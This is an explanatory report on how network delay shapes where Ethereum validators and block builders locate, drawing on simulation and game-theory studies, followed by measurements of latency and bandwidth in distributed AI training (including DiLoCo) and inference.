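Ethereum has no central machine to gather around, as trading firms do at a stock exchange. It is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many independent machines keep together. Anyone who deposits at least 32 ether, its currency, can run a validator, a program that helps extend the record. In every 12-second slot, the software picks one validator at random to propose the next block of transactions, and a committee of other validators votes on it. The proposer can earn more by waiting, because fees and trading opportunities build up during the slot. But the voters need to receive the block within about 4 seconds, and a proposer that waits too long may lose the whole reward.

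Validators assemble fewer than 10% of blocks themselves and get the rest from block builders, specialists that look for the most profitable selection and order of transactions. Ethereum does not restrict where validators or builders are located, so their operators can run them wherever they earn the most.

### What a region is worth to a validator

Yang, Öz and colleagues (2026), in *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms*, modelled validators that move between regions to raise their reward. A proposer's expected payoff in a region is:

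payoff = chance that the network accepts the block × value of the block at the latest safe release time

The latest safe release time is the last moment at which the proposer is still 99% sure that enough voters, normally two thirds, will receive the block before the deadline. The block's value comes from information sources, such as an exchange whose prices reveal a profitable trade. Each source's value grows steadily, at a rate a, but the proposer sees it only after a delay. For a validator that gathers the information itself, the value is:

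value of the block = sum over sources of [a × (release time − delay from the source) + starting value]

On its turn, the proposer compares all regions and moves to the one where it would earn the most if the gain over its current region exceeds the cost of moving.

The main theorem is that lower delay never lowers a validator's expected payoff. The relevant delays are those to the sources and voters if the validator builds its own blocks, and to the block suppliers if it buys them. If messages between region A and these parties are at least as likely to arrive within any given time as messages between region B and the same parties, then the latest safe release time in A is no earlier than in B, and the expected payoff is no lower. The proof assumes only that a source's value never falls during the slot. Being closer to the voters lets the proposer wait longer, and being closer to the sources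 gives it fresher information at any given release time. The gain can be zero, for example if a buyer moves closer to a supplier whose blocks it would never choose.

### Building a block or buying one

If a validator that builds its own blocks moves so that its delay from every source falls by δ, while its distance from the voters stays the same, it gains aδ from each source. Flashbots, a company that develops software for Ethereum's block market and employs some of the researchers, gives the example of moving 10 ms closer to each of 40 sources, which is worth the same as 400 ms of growth at one source.

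A buyer deals with one supplier, but the delay between them counts twice, once for the offer and once for the acceptance. Suppose the supplier must start sending out the block 3,500 ms into the slot, and messages between the two take 40 ms each way. The buyer must send its acceptance by 3,460 ms, and the newest offer it can have seen by then left the supplier at 3,420 ms. If the buyer moves 10 ms closer, it can wait until 3,470 ms and accept an offer that left at 3,440 ms. The block is 20 ms newer, twice the reduction in one-way delay. A reduction of δ therefore gains the buyer 2aδ, where a is now the rate at which the supplier's block grows in value. If the buyer can't use all of the extra time, the gain is smaller, but it is at least aδ. Having more suppliers to choose from doesn't increase the gain.

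The gains of 40aδ from building and 2aδ from buying are not directly comparable, because the rate a is higher for a supplier's block, which already combines the value of many sources. In their simulations, Yang and colleagues made the value of a supplier's block grow 40 times as fast as that of a single source, so that built and bought blocks would be worth about the same. Moving 10 ms closer is then worth up to twice as much to a validator that buys blocks as to one that builds them. Buyers still stay in place because they need only one good supplier nearby, whereas a validator that needs 40 scattered sources can be close to most of them only at the centre of the network.

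### What happens when validators can move

The simulations had 1,000 validators in about 40 Google Cloud regions, with delays based on Google's own measurements, and ran for 10,000 slots. Validators started evenly spread over seven large regions, such as Europe and South America. Yang and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each large region's share of validators and adding up the squares. The index is 0.14 if all seven have equal shares, 0.5 if two have half each, and 1 if one region has everything. These are averages over 20 runs:

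| Change from the standard run | Validators build blocks | Validators buy blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Only three sources or suppliers, in well-connected regions | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Only three sources or suppliers, in poorly connected regions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Moving is free | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moving costs half as much | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Moving costs 1.5 times as much | 0.17 | 0.14 |
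| Slots of 6 seconds | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| One third of voters needed | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Half of voters needed | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Four fifths of voters needed | 0.39 | 0.18 |

In the standard run, sources and suppliers are everywhere. Validators that build their own blocks gather mostly in North America, with a second group in Europe. Validators that buy blocks mostly stay where they are, because each already has a supplier nearby.

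Buyers move much more when suppliers are in only three regions, and they gather most tightly when those regions are poorly connected. A supplier in Johannesburg is far from nearly everyone, so moving there removes a long delay that the buyer would otherwise incur twice. The buyer loses nothing by being far from the voters, because the supplier sends the block to them. Validators that build their own blocks have to reach the voters themselves, and in these runs they gathered faster when the sources were in well-connected places.

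The cost of moving affects the outcome more than anything else in the table. Yang and colleagues set it high enough to prevent about 80% of the buyers' moves. If their growth rates are per second, as the other settings suggest, this cost is just over a thousandth of a block's value. Raising the cost from zero to about two thousandths of a block's value changes the outcome from everyone in one region to an almost even spread. The large difference between building and buying in the standard run therefore exists only within a narrow range of costs.

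The differences in reward that drive this movement are also tiny. At the end of the standard runs, the best payoffs typically varied between regions by about 0.2% for buyers and 0.4% for validators that built their own blocks. A small difference in rent, tax or electricity prices could outweigh that.

The outcome also depends on where validators start. Yang and colleagues repeated the runs that had few sources, starting from Ethereum's actual distribution of validators, which is heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. In three of the four cases, the index ended at about 0.5, well below the 0.79 to 1.00 that the same settings produced from an even start. With two centres already established, few validators gained enough to move. In the fourth case, buyers whose suppliers were in poorly connected regions left both centres and all gathered in one supplier's region.

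### Shorter slots and higher voting thresholds

In the model, the proposed halving of the slot to 6 seconds leaves validators' incentive to move unchanged, even though each millisecond becomes a larger part of the time available. The voting deadline moves from 4 seconds to 3, so every region loses the same second of growth and the difference in payoff between any two regions stays the same. In the simulations, the index for buyers stayed at 0.18, and the fall from 0.62 to 0.55 for the other validators is within the variation between runs.

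Rewards do become less equal in relative terms with a shorter window. If one region can wait 40 ms longer than another, the difference is 1% of a 4-second window but 1.3% of a 3-second one. This result assumes that even the most remote proposer can still reach the voters in time. If the deadline were 200 ms, many proposers could not.

According to Yang and colleagues, a higher voting threshold makes validators that buy blocks more geographically concentrated and those that build their own less so. A supplier needs more time to reach more voters, so a buyer has less time to spare and gains more from being close to the supplier. A validator that builds its own blocks has to stay within reach of more voters around the world, so a single centre is less attractive. The simulation results only partly support this. Concentration among buyers rose when the threshold went from half to two thirds,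 but did not rise further at four fifths. Among validators that build their own blocks, it fell clearly only at four fifths.

### Builders that share a reward

In Yang and colleagues' model, only one validator proposes in each slot and keeps the whole reward, so having other validators nearby doesn't reduce its reward. Some newer blockchain designs let several builders contribute to the same block, so that no single builder can exclude a user's transactions. Öz, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked where such builders would locate in *The Price of Decentralization in Block Building*. Each builder chooses a region and includes every transaction that reaches it before a deadline. If several builders include the same transaction, they split its value equally. The benefit to users is the total value of the transactions that at least one builder includes, so a second copy adds nothing.

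Suppose there are five builders and five sources, each of which only a builder in the same region can hear in time. The main source is worth 5 per round, and each of the four remote sources is worth 0.9. A planner who wanted to cover as much value as possible would send one builder to each source and cover 8.6. But the builders at remote sources would then move, one after another:

| Builders at the main source | Earnings of each | Earnings at a remote source | Total value covered | Potential |
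|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 8.6 | 8.60 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 7.7 | 10.20 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 6.8 | 10.97 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 5.9 | 11.32 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 11.42 |

Even the last builder to move gains, because a fifth of the main source is worth 1 and a remote source is worth only 0.9. Once all five builders are at the main source, none can gain by moving alone, which makes the arrangement a Nash equilibrium. The builders cover sources worth 5 in total, while the planner covers sources worth 8.6.

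The last column is a potential function, which rises by exactly what a builder gains whenever it moves. It adds up, over all sources, the source's value multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, with one term for each builder that covers the source. For example, a builder that joins two others at the main source receives a third of 5, and the sum for that source also grows by a third of 5. Every profitable move raises the potential, and there are only finitely many ways to place the builders, so the moves must eventually stop if builders move one at a time. Öz and colleagues proved that the same method works, on average, when messages arrive at random times.

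They also proved that builders in equilibrium always cover at least half as much value as the planner could. Imagine that each builder considers moving alone to its place in the planner's arrangement. It would earn at least the full value of whatever nobody else covers there. Added up over all the builders, these possible earnings are at least the planner's total minus the current total. In equilibrium the builders already earn at least as much as they could by moving, and their earnings add up to the current total. Therefore:

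current total ≥ planner's total − current total

The current total is then at least half of the planner's. It is 58% in the example, and it can be arbitrarily close to half in examples with more builders.

The crowding depends on separate owners and on the rule for sharing rewards. If one company owned all five builders, it would choose the planner's arrangement, because it would collect 8.6 instead of 5. Rival owners would do the same if all builders shared the whole block's reward equally. Each would earn 1 if they all crowded together, but 1.18 if one left to cover a remote source. However, Öz and colleagues point out that a builder covering nothing would receive the same share. Flashbots' *Why Location Choice Matters* also considers paying only when exactly one builder includes a transaction. This would discourage duplicates, but give builders a reason to make private deals for exclusive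 transactions.

### Why intermediate deadlines are the worst

Öz and colleagues also ran simulations with 24 Google Cloud regions and deadlines from 10 ms to 12 seconds. Most simulations had five builders, five high-value sources near financial or technology centres, and five remote sources in places such as Santiago and Sydney.

A source sends transactions throughout the round, so a distant builder misses those sent too close to the deadline. With a fixed delay, the share it receives is 1 − (delay / deadline). The next table applies this to a builder in Virginia, with one-way delays of 40 ms from London and 100 ms from Sydney.

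| Deadline | Received from London | Received from Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0% | 0% |
| 50 ms | 20% | 0% |
| 100 ms | 60% | 0% |
| 200 ms | 80% | 50% |
| 1 second | 96% | 90% |
| 12 seconds | 99.7% | 99.2% |

At 10 ms, a builder receives few transactions from outside its own region. Even a planner choosing locations for five builders would place them at the high-value sources and leave the remote ones unserved, so the builders' own choices do almost as well. At 12 seconds, nearly every transaction reaches the builders wherever they are. They may still cluster in a few places, but this leaves hardly anyone unserved.

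The loss is greatest at intermediate deadlines, close to the time a message needs to cross between regions. With a 100 ms deadline, a single builder in Europe can cover much of what several nearby sources send. The planner assigns the freed builders to remote sources, while self-interested builders stay and share the richer ones. When the high-value sources were worth ten times as much in total as the remote ones, the self-interested builders covered 97% of what the planner did in the median run. When the high-value sources were worth only twice as much, the figure was 88.5%, because neglecting the remote sources then lost a larger share of the total value. Both losses are far smaller than in the worked example.

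Öz and colleagues raised the number of builders from three to 12, with a deadline of 50 ms and high-value sources worth ten times as much as remote ones. The planner sent most of the extra builders to remote sources, but the self-interested ones mostly duplicated coverage of the rich regions. If only nearby builders can receive a source's information, ten of them can share a high-value source before any would earn more by having a remote source to itself.

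Yet sharing kept the builders from all gathering in one region. With a 50 ms deadline, when five builders could choose among five high-value regions, each took a different one. A rich source attracts builders, but each arrival makes it less attractive to the next, so the likely result is several clusters near several rich sources, with little coverage elsewhere.

Constellation, a multi-builder design for the blockchain Solana, has a planned cycle of 50 ms. Ethereum's 12-second slot is long enough that coverage hardly depends on location, although its proposers still compete over milliseconds near the voting deadline.

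### Where validators and builders are

Ethereum's validators are concentrated in more than one region. For *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024), Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues ran listening machines in Virginia, Frankfurt, Seoul and Zurich for three days in May 2024. A machine on the network normally relays votes on only a few of 64 channels, so votes it sends on other channels usually come from its own validators. The researchers used this pattern to locate about 161,000 validators, more than 15% of the total.

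| Region | Share of machines with validators | Share of validators |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| North America | 38.1% | 12.5% |
| Asia | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Oceania | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| South America | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Africa | 0.3% | 0.05% |

These shares give about 0.38 for machines and 0.53 for validators on the index that Yang and colleagues used. Most validators buy their blocks, but the simulation gave only 0.18 for buyers with suppliers everywhere. The measured figure is closer to the runs that started from two established centres. The European share is probably too high, because the listeners tended to find nearby machines and the one in Zurich found most of the validators. The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026) reports about 39% of node activity in the European Union, but this is a different measure because many nodes run no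 validators.

Delay explains only part of this pattern. About 90% of the validators that Heimbach and colleagues located were in commercial cloud data centres, 19% of them Amazon's. Four Pillars' *Is Ethereum Really a World Computer* suggests that Finland and Canada rank high because large hosting companies have data centres there. A few operators also make decisions for many validators. Heimbach and colleagues found 19,390 validators on one machine, while 27% of the machines had only one. With about a million validators and one block every 12 seconds, each validator proposes a block about once every four and a half months, so someone who runs a single validator at home would gain almost nothing by moving.

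Distance can also hurt validators in a way that neither model includes. Rejamong (2026), in *Ethereum's Geographic Blind Spot, Lessons from Running 25K+ Validators in Asia*, explains that each machine exchanges messages directly with only 6 to 12 others per topic and scores them on their performance. Slow responses lower a machine's score, and a machine with a low score can lose the connections it needs to respond faster. Machines in Europe and North America avoid this more easily because they have many others nearby.

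Block builders provide clearer evidence that delay changes behaviour. They sell their blocks through relays, go-betweens that run an auction in every slot, and most relays have been in the eastern United States or France. *The Geography of Block Building* (Data Always, 2025) compared two equally good builders in an early auction of this kind. The builder near the relay needed 210 ms to see a rival bid and get a new one accepted, while the builder across the Atlantic needed 290 ms, so the nearer builder would win about 58% of the time. Processing by the builder and the relay took up 190 ms of each total. If faster machines cut this to 20 ms, the totals would fall to 40 and 120 ms, and by the same calculation the nearer builder would win 75% of the time.

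Real auctions did speed up, and by July 2025 the leading bid at one large relay changed every 13 ms at the busiest moment, so about three changes could occur while a message crossed the Atlantic. In July 2024, Titan, a leading builder, had machines on both sides of the Atlantic, and each sent bids to relays on both sides. By May 2025, each machine bid only at nearby relays, because bids that Titan couldn't cancel quickly had become too risky. The machines had split into regional groups that no longer took part in each other's auctions, even though Titan owned them all. Titan is only one firm, but Data Always argues that any builder handling urgent trades faces the same pressure.

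Relays have also opened in Japan, which reduces the disadvantage to validators of staying in Asia. Without a local relay, prices from Asian exchanges have to cross the Pacific to an auction in Virginia and the result has to return to a proposer in Japan, which adds about 150 ms. The Glamsterdam upgrade is designed to let proposers deal directly with builders. Data Always expects this to weaken the incentive to locate near relays, but under Yang and colleagues' theorem, being closer to the builders they buy from would still never leave proposers worse off.

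### What AI agents would need to have in common with validators

Neither model includes how fast a validator or builder computes. In both, the choice of location depends on the delay relative to the deadline and on how much value each millisecond adds. Agents that became ten times faster would have no new reason to move unless their speed also led to shorter deadlines or made rivals respond sooner, as happened in the relay auctions. As with trading, the results apply mainly to agents that compete under short deadlines.

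The models also depend on agents having something fixed to gather around, as trading firms have a matching engine. Yang and colleagues and Öz and colleagues both set the locations of the information sources in advance. Agents that mainly consult one another have no such fixed point. They might gather where power is cheap or where the first of them happened to start, and neither model predicts which. Öz and colleagues note that even in blockchains, users may choose which builders to send transactions to, so builders and sources would influence each other's locations.

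Moving also has to be easy. Yang and colleagues assume that a validator can move instantly, which is realistic if its operator keeps synchronized copies in several regions. An AI agent that only has to send its working notes could move about as easily if the new site has free processors. Neither model limits the room at a site or raises its rent as more participants arrive, so both probably overstate how many would crowd into the best location. Yang and colleagues also assume that validators know the delays and rewards in every region. They expect mistaken estimates to slow the movement but not remove the incentive for it.

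Who owns the agents and how they are paid would affect whether they form one cluster or several. Suppose that rival firms run agents that monitor electricity grids in five countries and sell warnings, that a warning is worth buying only if it arrives within 100 ms, and that agents giving the same warning split the fee. This is close to Öz and colleagues' model, and the agents would probably gather near the richest grids and leave the poorer ones with late warnings or none. If a single firm ran all the agents, it would gain nothing from duplicate warnings and could place one agent at each grid.

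## Measurements from AI training and inference sites

Trading firms and validators choose where to put a whole machine, while the owner of a large AI model must also choose how far apart to put the chips that run it. The model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips must exchange results as they work. Engineers have measured how well this exchange tolerates distances from a few metres to the width of the United States. They measured chips working on one model, so their results bear only indirectly on where separate agents should run.

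### From the chip to the region

Most large models run on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta connects hundreds of thousands of them. Racks of GPUs form zones, several zones fill a building, and long cables join the buildings. The cables get scarcer at each level. Engineers call it 1:4 oversubscription when the GPUs in a building could together send four times as much data as the cables leaving it can carry.

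The last column of this table gives each GPU's share of the bandwidth when all of them send at once. The top two rows use NVIDIA's specifications for its GB200 racks. The other rows apply Meta's oversubscription ratios to a GPU with 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth outside its rack. This figure is for the GB200 and comes from *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

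| Level | Distance | One-way delay | Share per GPU (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its own memory | centimetres | under 1 µs | 64,000 |
| Rack of 72 GPUs | 2 m | about 1 µs | 7,200 |
| Zones of one building | up to about 5 km | 20 to 30 µs | 100 to 200 |
| Nearby buildings | about 10 to 100 km | 50 µs or more | 50 to 130 |
| Separate regions | over 200 km | 1 ms or more | 50 or less |

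A message takes about a thousand times as long to reach another region as to cross a rack, and each GPU's share of the bandwidth between regions is less than a hundredth of its share within a rack. Engineers therefore divide a model's work in several ways at once and use the longest links for the division that needs the least communication.

| Division | What each group of GPUs handles | When groups must communicate | Where Meta's large runs use it |
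|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | a slice of every layer | after every one or two matrix multiplications | within a zone |
| Expert | some of the model's specialized sub-networks | in every layer that has experts | within a zone |
| Context | part of a long text | in every layer | within a zone |
| Pipeline | several consecutive layers | whenever a small batch moves to the next group | between zones |
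| Data | a full copy of the model and its own share of the text | once per training step | between buildings |

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains why tensor division needs the shortest links. In each training step, a batch of text passes forward through the layers, and corrections pass back through them. With two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, the delay adds at least:

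waiting time per step = 4 × number of layers × delay of one exchange

With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges take 4.3 ms in total. If the slices were 1,000 km apart and each exchange took 10 ms, the total would be 4.8 seconds.

Even the shorter wait eventually limits training. With batches of 4 million tokens, a model of 400 trillion weights would need about two billion steps, so finishing in three months would leave only 4 ms per step, and more GPUs would not help. Epoch AI calls this the latency wall and notes that delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Larger batches raise the limit because they reduce the number of steps, and no current training run is near it.

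### Training one model at several sites

In ordinary data-parallel training, two sites might each hold a full copy of the model and process half of a batch of 2,000 documents. Each site computes a gradient, which is a list of how every weight should change to predict its own 1,000 documents better. The sites average their gradients and both apply the average, which keeps the two copies identical. They exchange data only once per step and can send the changes for some layers while still computing others. But neither site can start the next step until it receives the other's gradient.

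NVIDIA tested training across two distant sites with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then moved half of the work to Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 ms, roughly twice the minimum for fibre. The divided system kept over 96% of the single site's throughput, and the GPUs' useful work fell from 51% to 49% of their theoretical capacity.

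To save bandwidth, the GPUs at each site first combined their gradients locally, so that each held the site's total for a small slice of the model. They then exchanged these totals with the other site and distributed the result locally. NVIDIA doesn't give the capacity of the link, but it must have been large. At two bytes per weight, one full gradient is 680 gigabytes, which would take nine minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. NVIDIA sells GPUs and network equipment, so it gains from a favourable result, but the result is plausible. If a training step lasts five seconds, a 21 ms round trip is 0.4% of it.

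Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since Llama 4. Li and colleagues report that 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings, and that 99% of messages arrived within 85 microseconds between buildings and 40 within one. They describe the GPUs as well used, but they don't give the models' sizes or compare the runs with a single building. Their simulations of a 100,000-GPU run come closer to measuring the cost of distance:

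| One-way delay between buildings | Packets lost | Step time, data division between buildings | Step time, pipeline division between buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µs | same as the row compared | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 ms | none | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1 ms | 0.02% | 1.30 | 1.93 |

A delay of 1 ms corresponds to about 200 km of fibre. The delay does far more harm when packets are lost, because the sender can detect a loss only after a round trip and then resends the lost packet and everything after it. Meta loses more than 20 times as many packets between regions as within a building. Much of the harm from distance in these simulations therefore comes from lost packets taking longer to replace.

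Delay can also reduce bandwidth. One method of spreading traffic over many paths requires the network card to track every packet in transit, and a common card can track 512 per connection. With 4-kilobyte packets, each connection can have at most 2 megabytes in transit. If packets take 1 ms to arrive, the connection carries no more than 16 gigabits per second, however fast the fibre is. Operators can get around this limit by opening more connections.

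The best way to divide training across long links depends on the model. Li and colleagues trained a model of 17 billion weights on 64 GPUs in two groups, with oversubscription of 1:16 between them. Data division between the groups cut the time per step by 28% compared with pipeline division. For a model with 40 billion weights and 128 experts, pipeline division was faster, cutting the time by 49%. Data division sends changes for every expert, while a pipeline sends only intermediate results, whose size doesn't grow with the number of experts.

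Training across sites is no longer unusual. Lockwood, an engineer who worked on Microsoft's training clusters, says that Google trained its Gemini models at several sites, with a full copy of the model in each group of 4,096 chips, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", relaxes the rule that all copies must stay identical. Each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 everywhere and, after 500 steps, has fallen to 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. The average drop is 0.07, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.93. DiLoCo adds momentum, which moves the weight somewhat further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by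 a factor of 500.

The sites still have to send everything at once and wait for the slowest site. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) also removes the waiting. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace. At each step, a central program called the syncer collects one of the model's 24 fragments from whichever learners are ready, merges their copies and sends back the result. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. Each exchange has two training steps to finish, so with one-second steps, even a 260 ms round trip between London and Sydney would not delay training.

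Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the bandwidth between sites that a model of 5 billion weights would need to keep its chips computing 90% of the time. The figures are in gigabits per second:

| Method | Two sites, 1-second steps | Eight sites, 1-second steps | Eight sites, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 104 | 183 | 37 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.59 |
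| Decoupled DiLoCo, updates shortened to 4 bits per weight | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a real model of 12 billion weights with eight learners spread across the US Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. The bandwidth between sites was 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. The run was about as fast as the same method at a single site. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning such a run would have reserved more bandwidth.

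Decoupled DiLoCo is mainly designed to survive hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations at that scale, ordinary training that could drop broken parts and continue spent 58% of its capacity on useful work, while eight independent learners spent 88%. The researchers describe this, in terms of the CAP theorem, as giving up consistency between copies of the model to keep training available. An owner might therefore divide a system into loosely connected groups even if all the chips were in one building.

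Decoupled DiLoCo may produce a slightly worse model than ordinary training. With 5 billion weights, its model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. An earlier study of DiLoCo, cited in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), found that going from one group to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. The two findings can both be right. In Google's tests of a smaller model, ten times as much training text raised the average text score by 6.7 points, so losing a third of the computing power would lower it by only about one point. Differences of that size between runs are common, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed in the test scores.

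Other researchers have further reduced the demands that training places on network links. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined a relative of DiLoCo with pipeline division, so that participants too small to hold a whole model could share one. Compressing the messages between layers by 87.5% raised the prediction error of a 512-million-weight model by 3.8%. With this compression, the chips in a simulation of a 70-billion-weight model stayed busy more than 97% of the time over links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces the exact synchronization of all copies with approximate mixing, which degrades gradually when messages are late or lost.

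The links could also be less reliable than telecom engineers normally require. In *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fibre and found that a link could be down for 2% of exchanges with little harm, whereas engineers design such links to work 99.999% of the time. The result comes from a toy network of 22,000 weights, and Reddy's tests on language models covered only early training and short fine-tuning.

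All these methods work because training averages many noisy corrections, so a late or slightly wrong one does little damage. Agents that edit the same file or spend from the same account can't average their decisions. The success of DiLoCo is therefore good evidence that training can be spread across distant sites, but not much evidence about agents that need strict agreement.

### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

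Epoch AI asked whether a company could train a model using 10 gigawatts of power drawn from more than one site. That is more power than the largest US power plant can produce. Its design uses 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Each plant would have a data centre, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. Together, the data centres would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and train a model with 72 trillion weights in 100 days.

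The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates that batches of about 1.1 billion tokens would still be efficient. At that size, training would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows the sites about 250 ms per step to exchange gradients, so that training takes at most 5% longer even if none of the exchange overlaps with computation.

| Part of the exchange | Calculation | Time |
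|---|---|---|
| Signal travels through the fibre | 4,800 km × 5 µs per km | 24 ms |
| Sites transmit the gradient | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 192 ms |
| Total | | about 220 ms |

Nearly all of the communication time goes to transmitting the data, and the delay caused by distance is 0.5% of a training step. The MAREA cable across the Atlantic carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of the capacity of the link in the design. If the ring had to pass through such a cable, transmission alone would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the computation. Crossing an ocean would therefore be difficult for this run because of the cost of bandwidth, though the extra delay would be easy to absorb.

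On land, the bandwidth is affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and about $150 billion for the GPU racks. The design is optimistic in some ways. The chosen plants may not be able to supply their spare capacity, 23 sites mean more permits and more links that can fail, and nobody has trained a model of this size anywhere. The design also assumes that engineers have already worked out how to coordinate the GPUs within each site.

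Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because a single campus is simpler to run and would also suit future training methods that need more communication. It expects sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of several sites for training runs above 10 gigawatts.

### Training over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have tried to train models on scattered machines without dedicated fibre. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary data-parallel training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years over such connections.

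DiLoCo makes smaller runs practical. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes such projects, trained the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens. Its participants worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Even a 300 ms round trip is less than 0.1% of those 7 minutes, so bandwidth limited the exchange here too. Epoch AI thinks shorter updates and better overlap between computing and sending could allow much larger models.

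The supply of computing power is a tighter limit. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional ones. The largest active network had about a three-hundredth of the throughput of a leading data centre. The computation used in runs over the internet had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

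Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, although it could still produce models whose training is too dispersed for rules that rely on inspecting large data centres. It compares the networks used for this training with Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, and with the roughly $30 billion of equipment behind Bitcoin. These comparisons suggest that the networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their current size, which would take three to six years at the current rate. The range is wide because the two projects are very different, and the upper end requires people to earn money from taking part, as Bitcoin miners do.

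Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its scored attempts, is easier to distribute across distant machines. Machines can generate attempts independently, even with a version of the model that is two to five updates old. More than 800 machines contributed attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, and generating the attempts used four times as much computing power as updating the model. As generating attempts becomes a larger part of training, less of the work requires chips to be near each other.

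### Running one model and running many

Inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers, has very different communication needs within one copy of the model and between copies. Each token must pass through every layer before the next token can start. If tensor division splits each layer of a 120-layer model across several GPUs, and each layer requires two exchanges between them, each token requires 240 exchanges in sequence.

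At 750 tokens per second, a token takes 1.33 ms, which leaves at most 5.6 microseconds per exchange. A signal covers 1.1 km of fibre in that time. At 54 tokens per second, the limit is about 15 km. Computing and network equipment also use some of the available time, so in practice the GPUs have to be much closer, usually in the same rack.

Pipeline division would allow more distance but would slow down each answer. If the first 60 layers were in Chicago and the other 60 in Ashburn, each token would need one 21 ms round trip, so a user would get at most 48 tokens per second, however fast the GPUs were. The two sites could serve other users during each wait, so their total output would not have to fall. Methods that check several guessed tokens in one pass would raise the limit, but anyone selling fast answers still has good reason to keep each copy of the model at one site.

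A running copy of a model doesn't need much room. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) estimates from prices that an unusually large OpenAI model of 2025 needed about 120 GPUs per copy, and that a mainstream model of the time needed eight. Even the large one would fit in two racks of 72 GPUs. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design has room for about 1,530 racks, or more than 750 such copies. These copies can answer different users without exchanging anything, so they could equally well be in 750 different towns, and delay within a model doesn't explain why a company would put them in one place.

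### Whether inference must be near its users

People who build network sites in cities often argue that inference has to move closer to its users. *Why AI Inferencing Demands a New Network Geography* (Bryan, 2026) presents the case made by Hunter Newby, who builds internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, and so has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Newby defines zones by delay, such as less than 1 ms over up to 50 miles of fibre and less than 2 ms over up to 100, and has identified 125 US cities that lack a local exchange.

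Moving a model from 1,000 km away into the user's own city would shorten a round trip from about 21 ms to 1 ms. To test the claim against generation times, the table compares this 20 ms saving with the total wait for an answer that needs one exchange.

| Output | Time to produce it | Reduction in the total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, standard mode | 96.5 s | 0.02% |
| First token from the quickest model in Artificial Analysis' comparison | 350 ms | 5% |
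| 500 tokens at 750 tokens per second | 667 ms | 3% |
| 500 tokens at 17,000 tokens per second | 29 ms | 40% |
| A 10-token command at 17,000 tokens per second | 0.6 ms | 93% |

For a person using a current leading model, a nearby site makes almost no difference. The strongest case for a nearby site is a factory robot or another machine that must react within a few milliseconds to instructions from a small, very fast model. But a robot could also run a small model on board, which would remove the network delay. Newby mentions robots and connected cars, but also "agentic AI systems" in general, and most agents' tasks last far longer than the delay.

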